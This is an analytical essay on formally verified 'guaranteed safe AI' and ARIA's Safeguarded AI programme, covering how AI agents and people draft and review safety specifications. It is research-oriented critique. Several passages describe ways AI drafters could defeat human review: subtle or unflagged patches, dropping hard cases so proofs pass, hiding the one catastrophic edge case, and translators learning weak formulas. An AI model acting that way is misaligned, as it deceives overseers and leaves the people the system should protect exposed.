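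The critic also expected caution to lead to paralysis. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that when nobody can settle on one adequate specification, the verifier could use several, or a probability distribution over them. In the earlier case, doing nothing harms a hundred people in 1 percent of scenarios, and the controller would spare them all but harm Bob. Draft A permits the controller but draft B forbids it, so a system that has to satisfy both can't run it, and the hundred people are harmed in those scenarios. Doing nothing always passes both drafts because both use it as the baseline.

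Assigning probabilities to the drafts doesn't necessarily help, because even an unlikely draft can block a controller. Suppose the drafters are 90 percent sure that people meant draft A and 10 percent sure that they meant draft B. The controller that harms Bob then has a 10 percent chance of violating the right specification. If the limit on that chance is one in ten thousand, the drafters would have to be 99.99 percent sure that draft B is wrong before the controller could run.

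A defender in the same discussion agreed that the approach would most likely fail by producing an AI that does nothing. The defender thought some valuable tasks would avoid this problem, such as having robots install solar panels without harming animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, while talking to people only from a highly structured script. That seems plausible, but much of what people want from AI would still have no guarantee.

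The paper's self-driving car example offers a partial remedy, a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority, so a car could cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian. Ranking works when the rules cover different things, but if they are two drafts of the same rule, ranking draft A above draft B just means choosing draft A whenever the two conflict.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" replies directly to worries about specifications by arguing that most approaches to AI safety need them, or at least need a formal statement of what to optimise. This is a fair point when comparing research programmes, but it is less reassuring in a proposal whose main appeal is a guarantee.

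Ammann's reply is more specific. She would specify separately what the system should achieve and what it must avoid, and require it to meet both specifications. This stops a controller from passing by doing nothing, though it doesn't ensure that any other controller passes. She also describes a setup where an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler one stands by. At each step, the verifier only has to establish that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. If it can't, the simple controller takes over. This condition is much easier to specify than harm in general, but somebody still has to define the safe states, and if the definition leaves out maintenance crews, the setup won't protect them.

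She offers a way to limit an AI's influence on people's minds without defining bad influence. If the AI must prove that a solution is the only correct one before returning it, its only choice is whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. Many engineering problems have more than one good answer, so she would allow a looser limit where needed. An AI that drafts specifications couldn't work under the strict limit, because even the short rule about doing nothing has at least two fair translations.

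In her reply, she mostly narrows the claim. She doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain to specify safety in, and she prefers well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. Even there, caution can rule out useful things. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she would check each of its proteins against every protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pairing might let it in. She acknowledges that this would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

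Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* was one of the critiques she answered, was not persuaded. He complained in a comment under the post that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. He called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties, and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter replied that the framework paper was less than a year old and that funded projects to test it were under way.

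I think the narrowing answers the paralysis objection for some engineering systems and mostly concedes the sufficiency objection for everything else.

 Whether AI can help write the specifications for those systems is a separate question.

Andrew Dickson, in another of the critiques Ammann answers, accepts that AI will probably help with proofs but says many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. Ammann cites in response fast progress on mathematics benchmarks and WorldCoder, a system in which a language model writes a program describing its environment. Elsewhere in the post, she reports that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with proofs. WorldCoder is better evidence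 against his view, though it concerns world models rather than specifications.

Success with world models may not carry over to specifications, because their errors are found differently. A world model makes predictions, so an AI can write one, compare it with data and fix it. Ammann would also monitor the running system and switch to a more cautious controller when observations depart from the model. A specification makes no predictions to check, so if one for a power grid leaves out maintenance crews, every reading from the grid could match the model while the controller electrocutes a worker. The error in the specification would come to light only if a person saw that case and objected to it.

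AI can help by producing such cases, and this is the strongest part of the reply. A reviewer can check a case by working out what the formula allows, whatever the motives of the AI that found it. But neither the paper nor the post offers evidence on how many of the important cases an AI would find, or on how well people audit AI-written formal text. Ammann herself opposes fully automating world models, because mistakes or a scheming AI could then corrupt them. She wants human experts to do the writing, with narrow AI systems assisting them. If the same caution applies to specifications, it allows less machine drafting than Level 5, where AI writes all the parts and people only audit them.

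## How does ARIA's Safeguarded AI divide drafting and review between models and people?

The framework paper ranks kinds of specification but includes no plan for producing them. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme needed one. In the 2024 version, AI models propose changes to the specification and people review every change. The 2026 version uses far more AI agents, and it is less clear how much of their work people would read.

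### The gatekeeper workflow of 2024

Dalrymple called his safeguard a gatekeeper. An AI system could go into service only after a proof checker had accepted a proof of a claim like this one, in simplified notation:

For every C in I: probability of an unsafe outcome when the AI system runs in C ≤ p%

Here C is one set of conditions the system might start in, and I contains every C that somebody considers plausible. For a grid controller, C might be a January evening with one power station offline. People have to decide what counts as unsafe, how large p may be, and which conditions belong in I.

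Developers start with a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, and fine-tune (further train) several copies, each for one job.

1. One model discusses risks and benefits with people taking part in a collective deliberation. It turns their conclusions into patches, or small proposed changes, to the specification.
2. A second model talks with trusted groups of expert users and proposes patches to the world model. Other models propose world-model patches based on scientific papers and data.
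3. Every patch goes into a version control system, the kind of software that programmers use to record who changed what. People audit all of the patches and review them as programmers review each other's code.
4. The reviewed patches add up to a full safety specification, which includes I.
5. Only then does another model search for a proof that the AI system meets the specification, while a training process adapts the system to make it easier to verify.
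6. The proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. If it accepts, the system goes into service.

In step 1, the model might ask whether the controller may spare Ann by harming Bob. If the participants say no, the model could propose replacing draft A with draft B, and a reviewer would see one formula deleted and another added. Reviewing patches is a good way to catch mistakes they introduce, but it helps much less with omissions. If the first version left out maintenance crews, later patches may never mention them, so a reviewer could read every patch without finding the omission.

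Including I in the specification also makes some world-model patches more important than they look. Suppose p is 1 percent, and the controller causes an unsafe outcome with probability 3 percent when a heatwave coincides with a broken transmission line, and well under 1 percent in all other conditions. The proof search will fail because the claim is false. A patch that drops this combination from I, perhaps with a note that it has never been recorded, would make the claim true without making the controller any safer. Dalrymple sensibly wants people to develop new specifications "in light of shortfalls", but a failed proof search also gives everyone involved a reason to want a looser rule.

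### Why limit the drafting models to human level?

In his workflow diagram, Dalrymple limits the scale of the drafting models in steps 1 and 2 to "roughly human-level". The models used after human review, which search for proofs or become the deployed system, are "potentially strongly superhuman". His main text sets the same limit on drafting, describing "human-level or near-human-level AI 'copilots'" working under the supervision of human experts.

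The thesis doesn't explain why it treats the two groups differently, but the likely reason is that different things check their output. A proof checker will reject a faulty proof however clever the model that wrote it, but only a human reviewer checks a specification patch. A model much cleverer than the reviewer could, by accident or on purpose, write a patch with a consequence the reviewer wouldn't notice, and no later step would catch it. This reading fits Dalrymple's requirement that teams of people audit the world models, in a modelling language people can understand, because he treats those models as a root of trust for the guarantee.

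If that is the reason, the limit solves only part of the problem, because it restricts how subtle a patch can be but not how many patches arrive. A reviewer tired from checking hundreds of patches in a week can miss a simple error. "Roughly human-level" is also hard to define, since models are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others. Dalrymple offers no test for whether a model is within the limit.

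People who audit an entire model and understand every line could still miss something. Dalrymple warns in a footnote that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, which can encode bias "in hard-to-notice ways" when the model covers a subject like crime.

### Copilots, review software and drafting by hand

ARIA divides the programme into technical areas, or TAs. TA2.1, part of the machine-learning strand, was responsible for building the copilots. Dalrymple wanted to train models to be fluent in the programme's new modelling language, so they could help scientists and engineers describe a system's surroundings and write its specification.

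He gives seven examples of what these models might do. For instance, they could extract measurements from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, find equations in scientific papers, and discuss the parts of a world model with people, or possibly with each other, in threads resembling code review. All seven examples concern world models or the data behind them. So the thesis gives a fairly detailed account of how a copilot might learn that a transmission line overheats at a certain load, but much less detail on how it would learn that maintenance crews count as people the controller must not harm.

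In a later revision, Dalrymple renamed this work TA2(a) and added two-way translation between human language and formal language. Translating formulas back into English could help a reviewer who can't read them. But the reviewer would be relying on the translation, and if the model had information about what the drafters wanted, it might describe that instead of what the formula requires.

The same revision aims for world models at Levels 2 to 4 of the framework paper's scale, on which full human auditing starts only at Level 3. Level 2 is therefore hard to reconcile with Dalrymple's requirement, repeated in the revision, that teams of people audit the models. A similar problem arises with one task in the revised list, in which a copilot might conjecture a probability distribution over world models from data alone. People could hardly read every model in such a distribution.

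TA1.3 was to build the software people would use for their share of the work. In the first thesis, that work included drawing out stakeholders' goals, editing and auditing scientific models, and reviewing proved guarantees alongside sample trajectories, which are simulated runs of the system. Someone who can't read draft A could still watch a run in which the controller spares Ann and harms Bob.

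ARIA's February 2025 call for proposals asked for tools to elicit specifications from "diverse stakeholders", and for ways to write them together with AI assistants. By April 2025, ARIA's programme page also described AI assistants helping to review world models and specifications. So even under the original plan, a person reviewing a model's patch might have had help from another model.

ARIA said in its call that user reviews from teams across the programme would determine whether TA1.3 had succeeded. Users can say whether a tool is relevant, useful and fast, but they can't report errors they didn't notice. ARIA could measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting some in specifications and counting how many they find, but it didn't ask for such an experiment in the call.

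People would write the earliest models and specifications by hand because the programme's own tools weren't ready yet. The first thesis planned an initial phase in which many part-time teams would each take an application area, find out what its users needed, and draft the models and specifications. Dalrymple treated this as a stopgap, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has people write specifications as a rule.

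### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand

According to its page of funded projects, ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the programme's machine learning. It first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In its call for that phase, ARIA (2025) required the organisation it eventually chose to advance the state of the art in governance and security. In his first thesis, Dalrymple had asked for a diverse board to control what the organisation published or released, whose sole mission would be to ensure that the benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks.

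ARIA stopped the competition before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had also exceeded expectations. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable to him now that he expected many of the capabilities it would develop to "come online soon by default". He told colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, and its chief executive agreed.

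This reasoning is more convincing for proof search than for drafting. Dalrymple said in the interview that AI companies want new, difficult tasks for training their models, and that ARIA's tools could supply them. Feedback from a trusted proof checker is hard for a model to game because a proof must cover every case, not just the tested ones. However, that feedback rewards a model for proving whatever the specification states. If the specification leaves out maintenance crews, the model gets no reward for pointing this out. Companies could therefore train excellent provers this way without getting careful drafters.

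The cancellation also leaves ARIA without its own drafting models. Under the first plan, a non-profit with strong security would have fine-tuned them, and ARIA could have insisted on the human-level limit. Now the programme will presumably rely on general-purpose models from AI companies, which have no reason to limit their models to human level for ARIA.

Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that the £18 million went into the tooling strand, TA1, to expand its goals and speed up delivery. TA1 originally concentrated on controllers for physical systems, but its tools should now also help people verify software and hardware and audit systems made up of many AI agents.

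### Why the gatekeeper aim receded

ARIA had a separate reason for retreating from the gatekeeper. The original plan was for gatekeepers to become the internationally accepted way of using powerful AI. In an appendix to the first thesis, Dalrymple models this as a game between two players who each choose whether to use AI only with safety guarantees. The numbers are one player's expected payoffs, where 0 represents an accident and 1 represents winning the race with unrestricted AI and no accident.

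| | The other player uses guarantees | The other player does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This player uses guarantees | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| This player does not | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does better by using guarantees if it expects the other to use them (0.66 versus 0.51), and by leaving them out if it expects the other to leave them out (0.28 versus 0.08). Both using guarantees and neither using them are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects of the other. Dalrymple hoped that a successful demonstration would create a scientific consensus that guarantees were practical, and that this would move both players to the better outcome.

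The numbers depend heavily on his assumptions. He sets the chance of an accident at 50 percent without guarantees, which he calls the "minimally confident" choice, and at 0.6 percent with them. He also assumes that a player who uses guarantees alone wins the race only 5 percent of the time.

By May 2026, Ammann thought an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely to form in time. ARIA gives a related explanation on its programme page. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way of offering AI to users than a general-purpose chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available. ARIA says rapid progress has falsified this hypothesis. If people can already get dangerous models elsewhere, putting gatekeepers on some systems won't remove the danger from the others.

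ARIA therefore turned to what it calls societal resilience, which includes protecting systems that AI could be used to attack. It dropped a planned funding call for AI that controls physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus of its applications work. It is now giving £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. The shift to cybersecurity probably makes the first specifications easier to write, since specifying memory safety doesn't require defining harm. The 2026 thesis still lists power grids and medical devices as possible applications, so the harder specifications may only have been postponed.

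### A small team and a much larger fleet of agents

The new thesis describes an "agent fleet", many AI agents working in parallel on models, specifications, code and proofs. Ammann wants a small human team to be able to steer and audit the fleet's work. She thinks people most need to understand and carefully audit the specifications and assumptions, since a proof is only as good as those. TA1.3, which now covers human-AI interaction, is meant to make this oversight possible.

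The authoring tools would let people and AI write specifications and world models together, switching between informal statements and formulas, or between text and diagrams. For draft B, an engineer might write the rule in English, have an agent propose the formula, and then correct the set of people the formula covers.

Elicitation is used when people have trouble saying what they want, or when several people each know part of the answer. For example, a repair supervisor might know that crews sometimes work on lines listed as out of use in the control room's records. Nobody has written this down, so an agent reading the company's documents wouldn't find it. The tools should help the supervisor state the assumption and reflect on it before it becomes part of a formula.

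Auditing means giving people good reason to believe that the specifications and assumptions are right. Ammann suggests showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She seems to have in mind cases like the last row of the first table comparing drafts A and B, in which a rare disaster harms a million people. The first thesis already required people to audit every patch to a specification, but its list of what the TA1.3 software should do, like the list in the February 2025 call, mentioned auditing only for scientific and mathematical models. The new thesis improves on this by also calling for tools to audit specifications.

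Scalable oversight is meant to help people keep up with research that moves orders of magnitude faster than they are used to. The software would show people where their attention is most needed and let them trace a particular choice to its source. For example, someone asking why the limit in draft B was 10⁻⁴ should be able to find out which person or agent proposed it, and when. Ammann also lists tools for revising specifications as people learn more, and for checking during operation whether observations still fit the world model.

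| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who drafts | Models fine-tuned for the job, in dialogue with people | People and AI agents together |
| Limit on the drafting models | Roughly human level | None stated |
| What people review | All patches | Specifications and assumptions, carefully; other work stays open to review |
| Intended result | A gatekeeper for each AI system | A general toolkit for producing verified work |

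The intended main users of the formal languages have also changed. ARIA's page of funded projects describes the languages as being for teams of people "and, later, AI systems." In the new thesis, Ammann expects AI agents to use them most, and she plans to store specifications as structured data instead of text files, which agents can search and combine more easily.

A human reviewer would then read what the software displays. If a simplified view of draft B shows the threshold but hides the definition of "person", the reviewer could approve the draft without noticing that the definition omits maintenance crews. The program that makes the stored data readable would become part of the trusted base, at least for anyone who relied on it to review the specification.

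### Do people still read every patch?

The 2026 thesis neither repeats nor withdraws the promise that people will audit and review all patches. Ammann writes that the interface should surface the decisions people need to make and keep everything else legible enough to be reviewed "thoroughly", but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it.

This could mean that people still read every change to a specification or its assumptions, and leave proofs and code mostly to the proof checker. That would preserve the important part of the original rule, since the checker handles proofs better than people do. It could also mean that people read only the specification changes that the software flags. Ammann's concern for careful auditing favours the first interpretation, but her description of a small team overseeing a much larger fleet makes the second quite likely in practice.

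As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 agents each propose 30 patches a day, and five reviewers spend ten minutes on each patch they read. In an eight-hour day, the reviewers can read 240 of the 3,000 patches, or 8 percent. They can read every patch that affects the specification if those make up 5 percent of the total (150 patches), but most will go unread if they make up 20 percent (600 patches).

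Patches that affect the specification can be hard to find, because an agent could change whom draft B protects without editing draft B, by changing a shared definition of "person". A simple program could trace which definitions the formula depends on and flag any change to them, and storing specifications as structured data should make this easier. Nobody would have to trust the agents for that step. Judging which flagged change matters most takes much more judgment than a simple program can provide, and if an AI does it, a mistake or deception could keep the worst patch from the reviewers.

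Ammann also wants the planned database to accept some changes only when they come with a proof, so that every theorem in it is true as long as the checker and its axioms are sound. This doesn't make a specification right, but a team could store a requirement that any plan which electrocutes a repair worker must violate the specification, and have the database refuse changes that break this requirement. An agent could then no longer remove maintenance crews unnoticed. People would still have to think of the danger to repair workers before they could write the requirement.

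Ammann presents the approach as a bet that AI agents can greatly speed up formal methods without people having to trust them "blindly". She concedes that AI's usefulness "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The programme will keep monitoring whether alignment methods continue to work as AI becomes more capable, and whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

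The thesis doesn't discuss which tasks depend most on alignment. An unreliable model mainly wastes time in proof search, but in auditing, the agents that look for edge cases help determine what the reviewers see. An agent trying to get a lax specification approved could present twenty harmless edge cases and omit the one with a million victims. Each case presented would be genuine, so checking them wouldn't reveal the omission.

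### What HASH has built

HASH, a software company that builds simulations and models of business processes, leads TA1.3. In a company post also titled *Safeguarded AI*, its chief executive, Vilkinsons (2026), gives Brunch as an example of HASH's research on how people and AI agents can write, elicit and audit specifications and world models together. He adds that, under the new thesis, the programme has moved away from training models to build world models, which was originally the aim of TA2.1. He says HASH still thinks the question matters and continues to invest in it.

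The company also makes Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator for Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. In a net for a vaccine supply chain, each token could be a batch, and the places could be "in cold storage", "passed quality check" and "released to hospital". A specification might require every batch to pass the check before release. A warehouse manager could watch the tokens move and notice a wrong route without reading formal logic.

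In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview published on 25 June, Vilkinsons said that the hard part of designing UHURA, HASH's interface project, is finding the right level of abstraction. People may think of a supply chain as 10 steps when it has 50, plus 20 branches and several escalation procedures. Suppose one of those branches lets a manager release a batch under an emergency waiver while the quality laboratory is closed. The specification would appear to hold in the 10-step view. A reviewer would see the exception only in the detailed view, and would need some reason to open it.

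Much of the relevant knowledge has never been written down. According to ARIA's programme page, the team behind SAILS, HASH's supply-chain project, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and used what they learned to build mathematical models of the processes. This resembles the early manual work planned in the first thesis, though the page mentions models and not safety specifications.

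In the June interview, HASH's chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, said that people on different teams had used the words "model" and "specification" with completely different meanings, and that it could take them a while to find out. ARIA published the interview, which includes no results from tests of the review tools, at about the time TA1.3's 12-month review was due. Vilkinsons said that progress over the following year would mean "moving from technical foundations into real-world applications".

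## How much do other researchers in this family delegate to models?

Under ARIA's plans, people still read the specifications, or at least the most important parts. Among the framework paper's other co-authors, Christian Szegedy would let a machine decide whether a formal translation is correct, and Yoshua Bengio would let one decide what an English rule means. Sanjit Seshia has software write only the intermediate requirements, which a proof can then check. Atlas Computing, an organisation that promotes formal verification, would let AI help write specifications but wants people to examine them with conventional software.

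### Szegedy: proofs that grade the translator

Szegedy wants to train an expert-level reasoning system on all of the literature in mathematics and computer science. He was chief scientist at Morph Labs in September 2025, and the show notes to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025) give autoformalisation as his current focus. Dalrymple and colleagues outline his training plan in their section on the verifier:

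1. Language models extract statements and definitions from the literature and translate them into a formal language.
2. Few verified translations exist to learn from, so some of the early training uses cycle consistency. The system translates a statement into formal language and back again, and training rewards it when the result matches the original. A small but growing set of translations that people have verified supplies the rest.
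3. A second model, the prover, trains on existing formal theorems.
4. The two models then train together. The translator produces a formal statement and the prover tries to prove it, sometimes with the help of a proof sketch from the original text.
5. If the proof checker accepts the proof, and the statement is useful for proving other statements in the way its informal counterpart is, it counts as a correct translation. The translator trains on the statement and the prover trains on the proof.

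Once the loop is running, nobody has to read the translations. In Szegedy's original 2020 proposal, a machine also compares the meaning of each proved statement with the informal text. The framework paper's specification scale has no level for formal text that people don't audit.

The test in step 5 suits mathematics well. For example, a continuous function on a closed interval is bounded. If the translator drops "closed", the statement becomes false, because 1/x is unbounded between 0 and 1, and the prover will fail. If the translator writes "constant" instead of "continuous", the proof is trivial, but the statement doesn't help prove later theorems about functions that vary. A textbook has many later theorems, so there are many chances to catch a bad translation.

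Now take a safety rule, "the valve closes within five seconds of an alarm". Here are a correct translation and a weak one, for every time t in seconds:

Correct: Alarm(t) → ∃s : t ≤ s ≤ t + 5 ∧ Closed(s)

Weak: Alarm(t) → ∃s : t ≤ s ∧ Closed(s)

The weak formula requires only that the valve eventually closes after an alarm, so closing an hour later would satisfy it. Every valve that satisfies the correct formula also satisfies the weak one. The weak formula can also be useful. Suppose the pipe leaks 10 litres a second until the valve closes, and a pump restarts after the valve has closed.

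| Later statement | Provable from the correct formula | Provable from the weak formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pump eventually restarts after an alarm | Yes | Yes |
| At most 50 litres leak before the valve closes | Yes | No |

Whether Szegedy's test catches the weak formula depends on what else is in the text. The formula passes if the plant's manual contains only the statement about the pump. But if the manual also contains the limit on leaks, and the translator gets that limit right, the prover will get stuck, which may reveal the missing deadline. Mathematicians prove most theorems partly to use them in other proofs, but a safety requirement often comes at the end of the argument, and engineers may have no further statement that depends on it.

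The loop also relies on the source text being true. Nearly all published theorems are true, so when the prover fails, it is reasonable to suspect a bad translation. But a safety requirement describes what a system ought to do, and engineers attempt the proof to find out whether it does. Suppose the valve actually takes 40 seconds to close. The translator then gets no reward for the correct formula, which is false of the plant, but does get one for the weak formula, which is true. Over thousands of such rules, the translator could learn to write specifications that faulty equipment satisfies.

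Cycle consistency would probably catch the valve error, because a faithful translation back into English would omit the five-second deadline. But training rewards the system for recovering the original sentence, which it could do without a faithful formula. If the formula used a definition named ClosesWithinFive, the system could recover the deadline from the name even though the definition contained no deadline.

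Szegedy's plan is for training a reasoner, and an operator could still have people read whatever the trained translator writes. But a model trained this way might be poorly suited to drafting specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a prover could be fairly safe if it were given only mathematics and computer science, because it would then have little information about the outside world. That restriction is sensible for proof search, but a model given no text about repair crews is unlikely to check whether a rule protects them.

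### Bengio: a rule that stays in English

Bengio leads the research at LawZero, a non-profit that works on what it calls safe-by-design AI. In his proposals, an AI system estimates how likely an action is to cause harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the risk is too high. The proposals don't require a formal safety rule that people can read. *Introducing LawZero* describes the guardrail in plainer terms, as rejecting an AI agent's proposed action if it is "likely to cause harm".

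In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone could write the formal rule, because it seems impossible to them to state the difference between right and wrong behaviour formally without listing every case. They compare the problem to drafting laws, where people work hard to find loopholes when they stand to gain.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out a rule for rejecting actions. Their system keeps many theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that an action will cause harm. It also gives each theory a posterior probability, which measures how plausible the theory is after the system has seen the data. In simplified notation, the guardrail rejects action a if

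max over credible theories τ of P(harm | a, τ) > C

where C is the highest acceptable risk. The paper explains the idea with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If even the most worried member puts the risk below C, then the member who is right must also put it below C.

The system ranks the theories by posterior probability. It treats a theory as credible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, where α is a number between 0 and 1.

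The rule "Do not make things worse than doing nothing" shows how this handles ambiguity. Suppose the system gives 90 percent probability to the reading behind draft A and 10 percent to the one behind draft B, and the controller harms Bob instead of Ann in 1 percent of scenarios. The controller's chance of breaking the rule is zero on the first reading and 1 percent on the second, for a weighted average of 0.1 percent. If C is 0.5 percent, a guardrail that used the average would let the controller run. The cautious guardrail would block it if α is at most 0.1, because the second reading would stay in the credible set.

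Bengio and colleagues prove that this caution can provide a guarantee. Let δ be the chance of failure the designers will accept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the real risk never exceeds the highest risk predicted by any credible theory. For example, if the true theory's prior probability is one in a million and δ is 1 percent, α must be below one in a hundred million. The designers don't know which theory is true, so they can't use its prior probability to check that α is small enough.

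A tiny α also makes the guardrail extremely cautious. The researchers tested this in a simulation where an agent chose among ten actions with uncertain payoffs, and any payoff above a limit caused an explosion that ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were common. The researchers defined harm exactly, as a payoff above the limit, so the experiment didn't test how well an AI interprets a rule.

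More data normally helps a Bayesian system rule out false theories, because they make bad predictions. It helps less with the meaning of "harm", since two interpretations can predict exactly the same observations. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which the harm variable means that harm occurred with one in which it means that somebody recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, no observation can distinguish the two theories. If the records are inaccurate, the data will favour the second theory, because the data are the records. A small α keeps both theories under consideration, and if tampering with records counts as harm under the first, the system could try to avoid tampering.

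The 2024 paper requires a process that produces information about harm, rather than a safety constraint written down by developers, and leaves building that process to future work. One open problem is how to turn a rule in ordinary language into something that has a probability. Labelling enough examples by hand would be impractical, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a model to interpret sentences formally and to represent ambiguity as a distribution over interpretations.

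### Who interprets the English?

The 2025 paper assigns that job to a proposed system called Scientist AI, which is meant to explain and predict the world without pursuing goals. To vet another AI's action, it would estimate the probability that the action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and reject the action if that probability is too high. Adding an interpretation can raise this probability but never lower it. The guardrail therefore needs a good way to exclude far-fetched interpretations, or nearly every action will violate at least one of them.

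Scientist AI would be a new kind of system, trained from scratch. In the meantime, Bengio and colleagues would adapt existing language models as guardrails, while acknowledging that they are not perfectly reliable. One known problem is that a language model's probabilities may not fit together. A consistent predictor obeys the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z)

Here each value of z is a possible circumstance. Suppose a model estimates a 0.2 percent chance that switching on a power line will hurt someone. When asked separately, it gives a 5 percent chance that a repair crew is on the line, a 20 percent chance of injury if so, and no chance otherwise. Those answers imply a 1 percent risk. With a limit of 0.5 percent, the guardrail would allow the action based on the direct estimate and block it based on the separate ones. *Latent Coherence* (2026), a study of whether current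 frontier models satisfy this law without special training, cites earlier work in which language models violated even simpler rules of probability.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed version of Scientist AI so far. Its Predictor assigns probabilities to statements in natural language, which can include mathematics and code. The training data distinguishes "someone claimed that x" from "x", so that when asked about harm, the Predictor estimates whether harm will happen rather than guessing what people would say. For each claim in the data, the system must also consider, as a separate statement, whether the claim is true.

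In this version, the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. (The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that.) If the chance of harm is 0.1 percent when the system stays silent and 1 percent when it answers, the odds rise about tenfold and the log-odds by about 2.3. A rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million gives almost the same figure. So the threshold limits the relative increase in risk, and somebody still has to choose a baseline, as in draft B, which here means deciding what happens when the system stays silent.

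The argument for accuracy assumes that the Predictor understands the statements it assesses. Bengio and colleagues concede that skill with language doesn't guarantee that the Predictor interprets a statement as people intend. They suggest testing whether its answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations, contradictions and logical implications. Such tests would expose inconsistent interpretations but could miss a consistent misreading. For example, if the Predictor left maintenance crews out of "people" in every language, it would pass unless the tests happened to include a repair worker.

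They also limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false, and say there is no guarantee that the system will converge on moral truth. Whether a grid controller electrocutes Bob is a factual question, but a rule written in English also leaves the Predictor to handle whether harming Bob to spare Ann makes things worse, which may not be factual. Their safety theorem doesn't cover this kind of error either. It concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and measures danger by the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign given the same data and starting assumptions. They treat whether those probabilities reflect the real hazards as a separate question.

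If a model instead drafts the rule about making things worse as the formula in draft A, a reviewer can examine that one formula before the controller runs and discover that it allows the swap. With Bengio's guardrail, anyone can read the English rule, but the outcome depends on an interpretation inside the model, and that interpretation can differ from one action to the next. The guardrail is close to Level 2 of the specification scale, which has the same weakness.

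Bengio's approach has two advantages over that level as the framework paper describes it. First, the guardrail doesn't have to commit to one interpretation, so a reading that a human drafter would have rejected too early can still block an action. Second, the 2026 system can show the intermediate statements behind an estimate, such as "a repair crew is on the line", with a probability for each. A person could audit those statements, but only one decision at a time, and a grid controller may make thousands of decisions a day. Reading draft B once is much less work. It might be better to have the system list its most likely interpretations in advance and let people strike out the wrong ones, though the model would then be drafting specifications for people to review.

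### Seshia: people specify the whole, software infers the parts

Seshia, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, has worked on verifying systems that contain neural networks. The usual way to verify a large system is to break it into components, specify each one, and prove that the system is safe if every component meets its specification. This fails if a component has no specification, as with a network that recognises pedestrians. Seshia and his co-authors advise specifying the whole system in such cases, and the framework paper adopts this advice. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, Seshia's group would then use software to infer how to divide the system and what each part must do, with these inferred requirements called interface contracts.

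For example, a car might be travelling at 10 metres a second towards someone standing in the road. People would write the requirement for the whole system, that the car must not hit a pedestrian. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, plus another 5 if the brakes take half a second to act. Software could therefore infer that the detector must report any pedestrian in the lane by the time the car is 15 metres away. A verifier can check this by comparing the detector's report with the pedestrian's position in the world model.

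Who writes a contract like this matters much less, because a proof can expose a mistake. If the software had inferred 12 metres, the proof that the whole car is safe would fail. If it had inferred 50 metres, the detector might not meet the contract in fog, and the engineers would discover this when they checked the detector against it. The valve formula with the missing deadline would also be much less dangerous here. If people had written "at most 50 litres may leak after an alarm" as the requirement for the whole plant, a contract that only required the valve to close eventually would not be enough to prove that the plant meets it.

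However, contracts also contain assumptions. No detector can give enough warning if a person steps into the road 8 metres ahead of the car, so the proof correctly fails. A program looking for contracts that make the proof succeed could add the assumption that nobody steps out less than 15 metres ahead. A proof can check an assumption about the brakes against the brakes' own contract, but no component guarantees what pedestrians will do. The assumption about pedestrians would become part of the trusted base, and people would need to review it as carefully as the main requirement.

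Ammann recommends monitoring during operation, which works well for a gradual change, such as a road becoming icy. It helps less with the person 8 metres ahead, because by the time a monitor detects the broken assumption, it is too late for the car to stop.

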